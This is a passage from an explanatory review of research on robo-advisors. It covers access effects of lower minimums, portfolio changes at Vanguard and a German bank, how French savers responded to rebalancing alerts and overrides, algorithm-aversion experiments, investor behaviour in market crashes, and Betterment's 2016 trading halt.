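The old minimum had clearly held some people back. Of the middle-class clients who joined before the cut, 55% made a first deposit of $5,000 or barely more. Among those who joined later, only 9% did, and two-thirds started with less than $5,000. They seemed to be doing more than trying the service out, since 97% kept their accounts open during the study and 72% made further deposits.

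Wealthfront also spent about $3 million on advertising in the month before the cut. But most of the advertising went to richer areas, and Reher and Sokolinski found no sign that differences in ad spending between states explained the increase in middle-class clients.

The effect on risk-taking is harder to establish because the deposit records show what clients put into Wealthfront but not how their other investments changed. New middle-class clients put in about 31% of their liquid assets on average. They took on more risk if that money came from a savings account, but probably less if they raised it by selling a few individual stocks.

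The closest evidence comes from a free Wealthfront tool that reviewed people's existing brokerage accounts. The data pair 1,913 self-managed portfolios with the ones Wealthfront would have provided, though some of the owners never became clients. For the 354 middle-class investors, average volatility was 20.9% in their own portfolios and 13.7% in Wealthfront's. The risk specific to individual investments was 14.6% in their own portfolios and 3.4% in Wealthfront's. These figures describe how switching would change a risky portfolio and exclude any cash the person held elsewhere.

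### The estimated gain at Wealthfront

To estimate how much people benefited, Reher and Sokolinski built a model of saving and investing over a lifetime. People in the model earn wages, face unexpected changes in income and choose how much to save. They can invest in a portfolio like the self-managed ones or, if they can meet the minimum, in Wealthfront's. The welfare gain is

**q = (V₅₀₀ / V₅₀₀₀)^(1/(1−γ)) − 1**

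V₅₀₀ is a person's expected lifetime utility, a measure of well-being from spending, under the new minimum, and V₅₀₀₀ is the same measure under the old one. γ is risk aversion, which the researchers set at 4. The result, q, is the percentage by which annual spending would have to rise under the old minimum to make the person as well off as under the new one.

For new middle-class clients, access was worth as much, on average, as a 0.77% increase in yearly spending, or $308 a year for someone who spends $40,000. The gain was 1.68% for people aged 56 to 65 and 0.58% for those aged 25 to 35. In the model, a young person with little money soon saves enough to join even under the old minimum, while an older person may retire before reaching it.

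The gain depends heavily on what the person would otherwise have bought. It is still 0.72% if the alternative is a US stock index fund, but it falls to 0.23%, or $92 a year in the example, if the alternative is a target-date fund, which automatically takes less risk as retirement approaches. A simpler, existing product therefore already offered most of the benefit. Reher and Sokolinski reply that Wealthfront also adjusts the portfolio to a client's wealth, and that they left the target-date fund's $1,000 minimum out of their comparison. Both points support a gain above zero, though much smaller than the headline figure.

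### Whether the gains are real

A higher estimated return may only be compensation for taking more risk. This concern applies to the German clients, whose risky share rose by 9.5 points, but not to the average Vanguard client, whose estimated risk and return both fell. Under the mean-variance rule, an increase like the German one could help one person and hurt another. In the earlier example of a share fund and cash, the ideal equity share was 51% for a client with a risk aversion of 3 and 26% for one with a risk aversion of 6. Moving from 44.6% to 54.1% in shares is equivalent to gaining 0.02% a year in certain return for the first client and losing 0.44% a year for the second. Better diversification could offset some of that loss, but Loos and colleagues do not estimate the combined effect.

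The estimates also depend on what the researchers assume about a good portfolio. When Rossi and Utkus replaced the world stock market with the US market as their benchmark, the average Sharpe ratio of the old portfolios rose from 0.33 to 0.50, although the investments were the same. The average improvement per client fell from about 11% to 7%. An improvement under both benchmarks suggests that the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Rossi and Utkus say that measuring the welfare gain would require a fuller model that includes clients' wages and their wealth outside Vanguard.

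The assumptions matter even more at Wealthfront. In the model, its portfolios for middle-class clients earn an expected 10.2% a year above the riskless rate, compared with 7.6% for the US stock market, and have slightly lower volatility. Much of the advantage comes from bonds. If Wealthfront's portfolios had no more exposure to bonds than the self-managed ones, the welfare gain would fall from 0.77% to 0.20%. The assumed returns come from historical data ending in 2017. By then, falling interest rates had been raising bond prices for more than three decades, and investors could not count on that continuing.

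Reher and Sokolinski argue that their model is credible because it explains who joined without assuming that people wanted anything beyond a better portfolio, such as peace of mind. The model predicts the wealth of existing clients well, but it predicts that 43% of new clients would be middle class, and only 28% were. Even a perfect match would show only that people acted as though the portfolios were better, which is weaker evidence than higher spending in retirement.

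Clients chose to join, so Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal. They add that clients did not know Vanguard's algorithm before joining, so the new portfolios came from the software and not from changes the clients had already planned. This is convincing evidence of where the portfolios came from, but weaker evidence of what clients would have held otherwise, since someone close to retirement might have bought bonds anyway. Clients also saw the proposed portfolio before they accepted it, so those who stayed were partly people who liked it.

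The German bank's marketing allows a better test, because the bank chose at random which customers to invite and when. Loos and colleagues found that the risky share rose by 11.4 points for clients who joined after an invitation and by 7.9 for those who joined without one. If people had joined because they had already decided to invest differently, the change should have been largest among those who joined without an invitation. Among invited clients, the rise was also similar whether they joined within 30 days or later.

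But customers chose whether to accept the invitation, and an advertisement may appeal most to people who already want to invest more. The bank also randomly excluded about 7,000 customers from its campaigns. Comparing them with all of the roughly 106,000 customers it invited, including those who ignored the offer, would address this problem. Loos and colleagues plan to do this but have not yet reported results. Scheurle (2016) found that inviting clients to use robo-advice made them more likely to enter the stock market, which suggests that the offer itself can change behaviour but does not show that it improves portfolios.

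### One provider's choices in thousands of accounts

Vanguard clearly influenced what its clients held, even if the welfare gains are uncertain. Before joining, the middle 80% of clients had between 0% and 29% of their fund money in international funds. Six months after joining, the middle 80% had between 18% and 39%. By then the 55,202 clients held a total of about $45 billion. If Vanguard raised its target for international funds by 5 percentage points, its software would move about $2 billion without any client placing an order.

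When clients share an algorithm, the provider's good judgments and mistakes affect all of them. People who choose their own investments make different mistakes from one another, but an overoptimistic forecast in a shared algorithm affects every portfolio that depends on it. The benefit in the Vanguard data was that very few clients were left with an extremely inefficient portfolio.

About 36% of Wealthfront's clients chose a different risk score from the one it recommended, although few moved far from it, and they could not choose the funds. At the German bank, where clients had to pick between index and active funds, index funds rose to only 35% of their portfolios, compared with 81% of fund money at Vanguard. The two figures are not fully comparable because the German one includes investments outside the robo-advisor. Still, they suggest that a provider influences clients' portfolios through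 the decisions it leaves to them as well as through its recommendations.

Fewer than 5% of clients left Vanguard's service each year. Clients also paid less attention over time. Almost three years after joining, they logged in on about 1.5 fewer days a month than before, although they used the phone app more often. The app mainly shows what the portfolio is worth, so a client who checks only that would notice a large loss but could easily miss an expensive fund or a change in the target mix.

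## Alerts and overrides when the investor keeps control

French savers who could ignore their robo-advisor at every step often acted on its alerts. They ignored alerts most often when markets were falling. Their freedom to override the robo-advisor (to ignore, change or reverse what it recommended or did) cost them very little on average. In laboratory experiments, people accept an algorithm more readily when they can adjust it, even if they can hardly change the result.

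### How the alerts worked

In August 2017 Amundi, a large French asset manager, began offering a rule-based robo-advisor in the savings plans it runs for employers. Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, followed savers in these plans from January 2016 to June 2021. (Brière works at Amundi.)

Employees in the plans receive a sum each year as part of their pay and divide it among funds their employer offers. They usually cannot withdraw the money for five years or until they retire, depending on the contract. Before 2017 they had no advice on how to divide the money. The robo-advisor proposes a mix of the same funds based on a questionnaire. If a saver accepts, the software makes the initial trades. After that it cannot trade without her approval, and she can change the mix whenever she likes.

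The software emails her an alert when, for any type of fund,

**|ω − ω̂| > τ**

Here ω is the fraction of her portfolio in that type of fund, ω̂ is the target fraction, and τ, whose value is confidential, is the largest gap the software allows. The software also checks a measure of the portfolio's overall risk. For example, if the target were 30% in shares and the allowed gap were 5 percentage points, the alert would go out once shares rose above 35% or fell below 25%. The email suggests that she log in, where she can either approve the trades that would restore the target or do nothing. Subscribers received an alert in 8.6% of months, or about once a year.

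Few employees subscribed to the service, even though it left them in control. By November 2018, about 647,000 employees had access to it, about 190,000 had started the process, and 14,600 had subscribed (2.3% of those with access). *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (Brière and Bianchi, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found that savers were more likely to accept a proposal that differed substantially from what they already held. None of the subscribers had cancelled by November 2018, though savers who disliked the advice could ignore it without cancelling.

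### Savers who almost joined

Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with a random sample of 20,000 "robo-curious" savers, who started the profiling but did not subscribe. The table shows how much more the outcomes changed for subscribers.

| Outcome | Average | Extra change among subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Logins per month | 1.0 | +0.28 |
| Changes to the fund mix per month | 0.05 | +0.09 |
| Equity share | 22% | +3 percentage points |
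| Annual return after fund fees | 3% | +2.6 percentage points |

Some of the extra logins came from signing up. Excluding the month of subscription, the increase was 0.14 logins a month. The login records also end in November 2018, so they show little about whether the increase lasted. Still, savers who had to approve each change logged in more, while Vanguard's clients, who had delegated everything, eventually logged in less.

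Almost half of the extra trading came from recommendations that savers accepted after subscribing, while the number of trades they made on their own did not measurably change. The researchers hope that alerts will teach people to manage their money, and in Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), an interview about the study, they compare the alerts to a fitness tracker that makes people notice their habits. The trading records contain no clear sign of such learning, although subscribers had less reason to rebalance on their own when the software was already prompting them.

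Subscribers had still chosen to join, and a new interest in investing could explain both that choice and their extra logins and trades.

### What an alert changed

A second comparison largely avoids this problem. Bianchi and Brière knew the alert rule, so they could work out when the software would have alerted each robo-curious saver. Because these savers had declined the recommended portfolio, the researchers used the portfolio each saver held when completing the questionnaire as the target. The timing of an alert depends mostly on market movements, so a sudden interest in investing is an unlikely explanation for what savers did afterward.

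Robo-curious savers were about 10 percentage points more likely than usual to rebalance in months when they would have received an alert had they subscribed, probably because they noticed the market movements that trigger alerts. Among subscribers, who did receive alerts, the increase was 29 points larger.

The alerts also reduced the distance between savers' equity shares and their targets by 4.6 percentage points relative to the robo-curious group. The average distance at the time of an alert was 6.2 points. Most of this effect came from preventing drift. From the month before an alert to the month after, robo-curious savers moved 4.0 points further from their targets, while subscribers moved only 0.6 points closer to theirs.

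The robo-curious savers' targets were somewhat artificial, since these savers had never agreed to keep their old mix, and one who let her equity share rise may have been content with that. Amundi also reminded some subscribers to complete a questionnaire that regulators require. This reminder had almost no effect on their distance from the target, so subscribers' reaction to the alerts was not just a response to getting an email.

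### Why the gain in returns is uncertain

The 2.6-percentage-point increase in annual returns is very large for such a small change in equity share. If shares earn 5 points a year more than the alternatives, holding 3 points more in shares adds only 0.15 points to the annual return.

Bianchi and Brière attribute almost half of the gain to better rebalancing. They compared subscribers with 1,295 robo-curious savers whose equity share was already within 5 points of the recommendation. Joining would have changed these savers' equity share little at first, so the later difference in returns, 1.2 points a year, should mostly reflect how the two groups rebalanced. Some of it could also come from fund choice, because two portfolios with the same equity share can hold very different funds.

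The researchers also argue that the gain was not luck, because it was again 2.6 points when they estimated returns from each fund's exposure to five broad market factors. But this calculation removes only the luck in individual funds, not the luck in the markets, because it uses the factors' actual returns in those years. When they assumed constant expected returns, the gain fell to between 0.5 and 1 point.

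For the average account of €34,811, invested for 17 years, an extra 2.6 points a year would add about €19,000, and an extra 0.5 to 1 point would add roughly €3,100 to €6,400. Even the lowest of these figures is well above the fee for the service, about €257 over the same period.

### How ignoring alerts could cost so little

Bianchi and Brière measured the cost of overrides by calculating what subscribers would have earned if the software had rebalanced automatically after every alert. They put the loss at 0.025% a year in their introduction and 0.054% in their detailed results. The cumulative returns fit the higher figure better. From September 2017 to June 2021, automatic rebalancing would have returned 12.85%, while subscribers earned 12.61%, a difference of about 0.06 percentage points a year. On the average account, the two estimates amount to €9 and €19 a year.

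Yet subscribers rebalanced in only 44% of the months in which they received an alert. The rate was 22.5% during the market falls of October to December 2018 and February to March 2020, and 48% at other times. When subscribers did rebalance, they followed the recommendation about 85% of the time, and this did not change during the falls. Falling markets therefore seem to have led subscribers to leave their accounts alone more than to trade against the advice. The records cannot show whether those who did nothing had rejected the advice or just avoided looking.

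Ignoring an alert usually cost investors little, because the gaps between their actual and planned portfolios were small and could lead to either a gain or a loss. After a market fall, shares make up less of the portfolio than planned, so the software recommends buying more. Suppose a saver with €35,000 ignores an alert when her equity share is 6.2 points too low, which leaves her with about €2,170 too little in shares. If shares then rise 10% and her other funds do not move, she misses a gain of €217, and if shares instead fall another 10%, she avoids a loss of the same size. Over many savers and months, most of these gains and losses cancel.

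The two falls also lasted only five months out of almost four years. Judging by the response rates, about one alert in six arrived during them, so even a sharp drop in compliance had a limited effect on the average.

Individual savers could gain or lose much more. About 5% of subscribers would have earned at least 2.9 points a year more with automatic rebalancing. Another 5% did at least 1.3 points better by not following it exactly, and the top 1% did at least 8.7 points better. It is unclear from the study whether these better results came from good judgment or luck. Age, sex and wealth explained little of the differences in how people responded to alerts.

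Returns also don't fully measure the harm of ignoring an alert. If a saver ignores one after shares have risen, she keeps more in shares than she had planned. This will often raise her return, and the calculation includes the higher return as a benefit of overriding, even though she is taking more risk than she chose.

The low cost of overrides also casts doubt on the estimated gain from rebalancing. If acting on all the ignored alerts would have added only about 0.05 points a year, it is hard to see how acting on the other 44% could have added 1.2 points. The gap may exist partly because robo-curious savers let their portfolios drift for years, while a subscriber who ignored one alert could act on the next. But other differences between the two groups probably explain much of it.

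### Trading that goes ahead unless the investor objects

In the French plans, a saver who did nothing kept the portfolio she had. Lambrecht and colleagues ran an experiment from May to July 2022 in which one group, called SOFT-ROBO, only received advice. In another group, called HARD-ROBO, the recommended trades went ahead if participants did nothing.

Before the experiment, participants chose among five lotteries, and the researchers used each person's choice to set how much risk to recommend. At the end, the researchers paid 100 randomly selected participants the full value of their portfolios.

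In about 10% of weeks, HARD-ROBO participants overrode the algorithm and ended up with a worse portfolio. They visited the platform more than the other groups, although they had the least need to. In the last week, 56% of them visited, compared with 42% of the SOFT-ROBO group and 36% of those investing alone. About two-thirds of the HARD-ROBO participants who visited were checking their portfolios or confirming the algorithm's choice, and the other third came to change that choice.

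HARD-ROBO participants who visited the platform moved further from the recommended portfolio right after a week in which every risky asset lost money. Such a week was one of three equally likely outcomes. Their distance from the recommendation grew by an average of 0.05 on a scale that adds up the squared differences in portfolio shares, which is about the result of moving 16% of a recommended portfolio from one asset to another. The SOFT-ROBO group showed no clear change. A bad week was no reason to distrust the algorithm, because each week's outcome was independent of the last.

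Some participants also used the override to buy the dominated asset. One emailed the researchers, calling the asset clearly the best choice and promising to overrule the bot until its advice changed.

Following the algorithm was always optimal by design, so the HARD-ROBO group's average loss of £2.55 out of £50 came entirely from overrides. That is 5% of the starting sum in ten weeks, around a hundred times the higher French estimate for a whole year. But the two figures measure different things. The £2.55 includes the cost of taking more or less risk than a person wanted, while the French figure covers only returns, so lucky overrides offset unlucky ones. The experiment's riskiest assets could also lose 90% of their value in a week.

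Participants' actual earnings are less informative. The average portfolio ended at £19.22, partly because cash lost 10% of its value every week to discourage people from holding it. Someone who kept all £50 in cash would have finished with £17.43. Lambrecht and colleagues did not judge the groups by their final balances, because a cautious person may reasonably accept a lower average payout in return for less risk.

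Automatic trading also kept almost everyone from ending up with only cash, but part of this effect is mechanical, because the algorithm invested for the HARD-ROBO group while the other two groups started with all their money in cash and had to act to invest it. A participant could also count as invested with only 7% of her money in risky assets, because the portfolio recommended from the fourth week onward was 76% to 93% cash for the three most cautious of the five risk levels.

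### People accept an algorithm they can adjust

Every HARD-ROBO participant could override the algorithm, so the experiment cannot show whether being able to do so made them more willing to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested this directly with a statistical model that predicted students' scores. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does at least as well as the alternative.

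In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a maths test and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use their own predictions or those of a model they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

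A second study with 816 people recruited online tested how much freedom they needed.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

An adjustment of up to 2 percentiles can correct only a small part of a typical error of 17.5 percentiles, yet it attracted almost as many people as an adjustment of up to 10 percentiles. People who could adjust the predictions by up to 2 percentiles changed them by only 1.3 on average.

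In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people a method for making ten predictions, then let them choose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it without adjustments in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its predictions. Having some control at first apparently made people more willing to give it up later. However, the second group had made no predictions of their own, so they had not seen how poor their judgment could be.

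Limits on adjustment also improved accuracy. In the second round, people who chose to adjust by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. These people had chosen their own method, but everyone offered limited adjustment, whether or not they used it, was also more accurate on average than everyone offered free adjustment.

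People also prefer predictions they can adjust when those predictions come from another person. In a further experiment, letting people adjust predictions by 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's predictions from 21% to 41%.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a similar effect with a machine-learning model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Among people who could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use it, compared with 51% of those who could not. Charts explaining how the model worked made little difference, with 64% of people who saw them choosing the model, compared with 60% of those who did not. The study had only 280 participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the charts.

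### When an override gives real control

An override gives people real control only if it lets them change the result enough to matter. The French savers could reject any trade or choose a different mix. A person who can adjust a prediction by 2 percentiles has very little control, even if she feels much better about the model. E-Trade and Wells Fargo let clients move one risk level up or down, which gives them a degree of control between these two. The forecasting experiments suggest that this option could attract clients who never use it.

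Control can also make people less careful. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment by Brandimarte and colleagues in which people disclosed more sensitive information when they could choose which of their survey answers would be published.

When trades go ahead unless the client intervenes, a low override rate is weak evidence of agreement, because clients who forgot to look at the recommendation count as having accepted it. The low rate would be more convincing if the provider could show that clients had looked first.

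Even an attentive person needs a way to tell good advice from bad. HARD-ROBO participants could override, but they often did so for poor reasons, such as a recent loss or an asset that only looked attractive. Better incentives may help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with money at stake were more likely to override AI advice and gave more accurate answers. People can also improve on a good model. In the bicycle experiment by Bohlen and colleagues, 68 of the 280 participants predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions.

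Most of this evidence probably understates the value of an override, because the algorithm was usually better than the person using it. Real investors sometimes have information the software lacks. A saver who expects to lose her job, for example, may have a good reason to ignore an alert to buy shares. A fairer test would give participants such private information, make some recommendations wrong, and measure whether people override the wrong ones more often than the sound ones.

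## What automated advice did when markets fell

Few robo-advisor clients sold when markets fell in August 2015 and early 2020. The software may explain only part of this, since most other investors also left their portfolios alone. In Taiwan, robo-advisor clients lost less in the 2020 crash because the software itself moved their money out of risky funds.

### The cost of selling in a panic

Panic selling means selling a large part of one's risky investments because prices have fallen sharply, even though one's goals and need for money have not changed. Suppose two investors each had $10,000 in a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on 19 February 2020. By 23 March the index had fallen about 34%, leaving each with about $6,600. One sold that day and kept the cash. The other kept her shares, which were worth about $11,100 before dividends by the end of the year, $4,500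 more than the seller had.

After a 34% fall, prices have to rise about 52% to recover, and an investor in cash misses any of that rise that comes before she buys again. The index regained its February level in August 2020.

The example uses the worst day to sell, which nobody could have identified at the time. If prices had kept falling, the seller would have looked wise. She might also have sold for a good reason, such as losing her job. Researchers count withdrawals, trades and cuts in risk, and some of these are not caused by panic.

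### Software that cut risk for its clients

In *Judge me on my losers*, Liu, Yang and Wen (2023) used daily records from an online platform where people could invest on their own, through a robo-advisor, or both. They matched robo-advisor users with non-users who had similar characteristics and portfolios before the crash, then compared the two groups' returns.

Everyone lost money in the four weeks after 24 February 2020, but on a platform in Taiwan, a robo-advisor user with an average portfolio of $43,208 lost $1,599 less than a similar investor who didn't use a robo-advisor. The difference was 3.7% of the portfolio. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks* (2024), which reports these figures, also gives a daily advantage of "nearly 13%". This is probably a mistake for 0.13 percentage points, which is 3.7% divided by 28 days.

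The two groups traded about equally often, so none of the gap in losses seems to have come from trading less. The software moved money into safer funds, while people investing alone kept roughly the same level of risk. Liu and colleagues say this explains part of the gap.

People investing alone stayed the course, as advisers usually recommend, rather than panic selling, and it cost them money. The robo-advisor cut risk in a falling market, which would look like panic if a person did it. This worked partly because prices kept falling for most of the four weeks, which ended close to the market's lowest point. The choice of dates does not fully explain the result, because users also kept their advantage in the recovery that began in late March, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune. But a single crash cannot show whether the software would time the next one as well.

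Robo-advisors that hold a fixed mix of shares and bonds buy shares when they fall relative to bonds. If a client has $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, and shares fall 34% while bonds stay level, she has $7,960, with just under half of it in shares. To restore the 60% target, the software sells bonds and buys $816 of shares near the bottom. Her portfolio has lost about 20%, compared with 34% for shares alone, which may give her less reason to panic.

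The Taiwanese study has an unusually good check on whether robo-advisor users were simply better investors. Many users also managed some of their money themselves, and their advantage came from the assets the software ran. If they had been calmer or more skilful than the investors they were matched with, the money they managed themselves should have done better too. In normal markets, they earned about the same as other investors.

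### Withdrawals at a French robo-advisor

At a large French robo-advisor, more clients withdrew money in March 2020 than in any other month from 2018 to October 2021, but they were still a tiny minority. In *Good old lockdown*, Boulu-Reshef and Jones had records of 36,337 clients and analysed the 15,191 who had joined by the end of June 2020. Rule-based software runs the portfolio, and clients can only deposit money, withdraw it or switch between ten risk levels.

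| Month in 2020 | One-off deposits | Amount | Withdrawals | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2,529 | €9.9 million | 74 | €0.9 million |
| March | 3,785 | €10.2 million | 141 | €2.5 million |
| April | 2,963 | €7.3 million | 66 | €0.7 million |

Between about 9,900 and 15,200 people had signed up by March, so the 141 withdrawals came from roughly 1% of them. One-off deposits totaled four times the amount withdrawn. Some of that money came from new clients, but people who had joined before mid-2019 also became more likely to make one-off deposits during the crash. Boulu-Reshef and Jones see this as a sign that some were trying to buy at low prices.

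They also conclude that clients cut back on regular monthly saving, but the evidence for this is weaker. Considered separately, the crash and the first lockdown were each associated with regular deposits becoming less likely. For the weeks when the two overlapped, the estimates include an opposite effect large enough to cancel both declines.

The study does not identify who sold, because withdrawals were too rare to analyse. It also leaves out clients who became frightened and moved to a lower risk level without withdrawing money. In early 2020, Yomoni, another French robo-advisor, received a huge number of calls from worried clients asking for a more cautious portfolio, according to Anytime's *Robo-advisors seek to reassure investors in the face of Covid-19*.

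Clients who had chosen more risk than the software advised stood to lose more in a crash. Boulu-Reshef and Jones say that most clients accepted the recommended level but give no percentage. The average recommended and chosen levels were both about 7 out of 10, but the averages could match even if some clients chose more risk than advised and others chose less.

*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a newer trial covering 4,645 contracts at an unnamed leading French robo-advisor. In 2,093 of them, or 45%, the client chose a different risk level from the one recommended, and 1,645 of those clients chose a higher one. Acceptance was between about 80% and 90% for most of the cautious and middle levels but below 50% at level 8, which holds 70% in shares. Almost three-quarters of the clients who rejected level 8 chose level 10, which holds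 only shares.

If share prices fell 34%, a client with a level 8 portfolio would lose about 24% of her money on shares, compared with 34% at level 10. The trial covered only the choice at sign-up, so it cannot show whether people who raised their risk were also quicker to sell.

### American savers who never chose their funds

Many American workers have a 401(k), a retirement account run through their employer. If they do not pick investments, the employer puts their money in a default investment, often a target-date fund. Like robo-advisors, these funds trade without asking the saver, but they give everyone of about the same age the same mix of investments. Many savers ended up in them without choosing, so the funds offer a partial test of whether people with automated investments stay calm only because calm people choose automation.

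Blanchett, Finke and Reuter found that savers who had delegated their investments this way made fewer badly timed trades in the 2020 crash than those who managed their own accounts. Finke suggests in a ThinkAdvisor interview about this and related research (*Michael Finke*, 2023) that people in a target-date fund don't feel responsible for acting when the market crashes.

A Morningstar study by Blanchett, Perrin and Velasquez covered 520,556 savers over the whole of 2020, according to a summary by NAPA, a US association of retirement plan advisers. Only 3.5% of savers in target-date funds left them. Among those who managed their own accounts, about 13% changed their equity share by more than 5 percentage points. Those who made changes tended to become more cautious, and their equity share fell by an average of 17 percentage points in the first quarter. The researchers estimate that the changes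 reduced their return for the year by about 7.5 percentage points.

The 3.5% and the 13% measure different actions, since moving a few points is a smaller step than leaving a fund. They are still consistent with the findings of Blanchett, Finke and Reuter. But most people who ran their own accounts didn't make a large change either.

The same study covers managed accounts, which tailor a portfolio to each saver. Some employers use them as the default, while at others savers have to request one. Over the year, 2.8% of the savers placed in a managed account by default left it, compared with 3.1% of those who had asked for one. This is evidence against the idea that automation looked good only because calm people sought it out, since the savers who asked should then have been clearly more likely to stay.

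This comparison does not remove selection entirely. People who care a lot about investing often leave the default early and run their own accounts, so those still in it when a crash comes are partly people who rarely change anything.

That passivity can also hurt them. During the pandemic, the US government temporarily made it easier for people to withdraw money from retirement accounts. Another study Finke worked on found that savers in default investments were less likely to use this option if they worked in industries with widespread unemployment, though some of them probably needed the money.

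### The fall of April 2025

Client data from more recent falls come mostly from providers and are much less complete. US shares dropped sharply in early April 2025 after the government announced new tariffs, then recovered when it paused many of them on 9 April. Wealthfront reported that deposits into its automated accounts rose 330% in one day during the fall and stayed high the next day. On 9 April, most deposits arrived before the news of the pause.

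A one-day rise of 330% in deposits could be a small amount of money if deposits were low the day before. Deposits also come from the clients most willing to buy, so they don't show how many others sold.

*While tariffs roil Wall Street, individual investors stay in stocks* (IBJ, 2025) reports that roughly 97% of Vanguard's account-holders had made no trades in 2025 by mid-April, which was about normal. If a robo-advisor reports that 97% of its clients stayed invested, that therefore shows very little about its effect on them unless it can point to similar investors who did not.

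S&P Global (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion from money flows, describing a "panic sell" by individual investors who then bought back in as the market rebounded. Both accounts can be right, because Vanguard counted people, many of them saving for retirement, while S&P Global added up dollars. A minority of active traders could therefore account for much of the selling.

Moving to cash at the wrong time was expensive. Vanguard's *Staying the course wins again* calculates that someone who kept a balanced portfolio was nearly 10% better off by 24 June than someone who moved to cash on 8 April and stayed there. Someone who moved to cash for only one week ended up about 5% behind. Like the March 2020 example, both figures assume a sale almost exactly at the bottom of the market.

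### Four explanations for the lack of selling

Robo-advisor clients may have been calmer people to begin with. The French clients were about 34 on average when they joined, had around €160,000 to €200,000 in financial assets and planned to invest for at least ten years, so most had little reason to sell in a hurry. In Betterment's *Retail Investor Survey 2025* (2025), 71% of people who used digital investing platforms or robo-advisors had a positive financial outlook, compared with 42% of those who did not. Betterment is itself a robo-advisor provider, and its survey cannot show whether people were optimistic before they used these services. The Taiwanese and American evidence suggests that temperament is not the whole explanation.

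Another possibility is that the software trades for them. A client with a fixed mix does not have to decide whether to buy shares in a crash, but the French savers who had to approve each trade followed fewer alerts when markets fell. In Taiwan, the software's own trades are the best-supported explanation for the smaller losses. Even with automatic trading, clients can still withdraw or lower their risk level, and overrides grew after bad weeks in the experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues.

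Clients might also keep their investments because they check their accounts less often, as Rossi and Utkus found at Vanguard. In the 2020 crash, American savers in target-date funds were far less likely than those who managed their own investments to phone the company that ran their account.

Inattention does not fit what happened at Wealthfront in August 2015, when many clients evidently looked at their accounts and still did nothing. Logins jumped after the Dow Jones index fell about 1,100 points within minutes of the market's opening on 24 August. The chief executive, Adam Nash, told InvestmentNews in *For robo-advisers, the next bear market will be a big test* that fewer than 1% of clients lowered their risk scores as a result.

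Of the possible explanations, reassuring messages have the least direct evidence. Nalo, a French robo-advisor, told its clients in early 2020 that "the best advice is to be patient", and Yomoni urged callers to think long term. Neither example shows what the clients would have done without the message.

Phone calls to American retirement plans are weak evidence that human reassurance helps. During the crash, savers in managed accounts were more likely to call than those in target-date funds, but far less likely to trade than people who invested for themselves. Savers in target-date funds seldom called, but when they did, they often made a trade. Finke told ThinkAdvisor that the difference was probably that managed-account savers had access to an adviser who could calm them down. But the callers may have differed in other ways. For example, those in target-date funds may have already decided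 to sell before they phoned.

A provider could test this explanation cheaply by sending a reassuring message to a random half of its clients the next time markets fall, then comparing withdrawals and changes in risk level between the two halves. Offering a phone call to some of the message recipients, chosen at random, would show whether talking to a person has any effect beyond that of the message.

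### Betterment's trading halt

On Friday 24 June 2016, the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union, Betterment placed no trades between the market's opening at 9:30 and noon, so its customers could not sell during that time. The firm managed $4.8 billion at the time, according to Reuters' *Robo-adviser Betterment suspended trading during Brexit upheaval*. Betterment never traded in the first half hour of the day, as its spokesman Joe Ziemer explained in ThinkAdvisor's *Why Betterment Delayed Trading After Brexit Vote* (2016), so the halt added two hours to the usual wait.

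The people who ran Betterment, not its algorithm, decided to halt trading after the Brexit vote. The firm told the financial advisers who used its service for their clients about the halt, but not the customers who had accounts with it directly, according to InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016).

Betterment's defence was that clients had hired it to make such decisions as their fiduciary, with a legal duty to act in their interest. Ziemer complained that critics were treating the firm as a day-trading platform, and said human advisers delay trades all the time. The firm also wanted to spare clients the higher cost of trading in a disorderly market, when the gap between buying and selling prices can widen. Its client agreement allowed it to suspend access because of market volatility, with or without notice.

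Critics called the halt impulsive and overly paternalistic, according to CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016). The rival robo-advisors Wealthfront, SigFig and FutureAdvisor kept trading. Mike Sha, SigFig's chief executive, argued that a provider should stop only when the market is failing to execute trades properly, which was not happening that morning. The consultant Matthew Fronczke added that withdrawing money could have been the right decision for some clients. A traditional adviser would have discussed it with them first.

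It is also unclear whether waiting saved money. In a reader comment on RIABiz's *Betterment shut down trading post-Brexit to dodge 'trading blindly into extraordinary volatility'*, Tad Borek argued that prices of exchange-traded funds were extremely volatile only very early in the day, within the half hour that Betterment normally avoided. He read the price charts as showing that sellers got less on average by waiting until noon, while buyers may have benefited by chance. For example, a client selling $10,000 of a fund would save $20 if waiting cut her trading cost by 0.2% of the sale, but would lose $100 if the price fell 1% in the meantime.

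A trading halt of a few hours protects clients from panic selling only if they change their minds before it ends. Judging whether they did would require knowing how many tried to sell that morning and how many still wanted to at noon.

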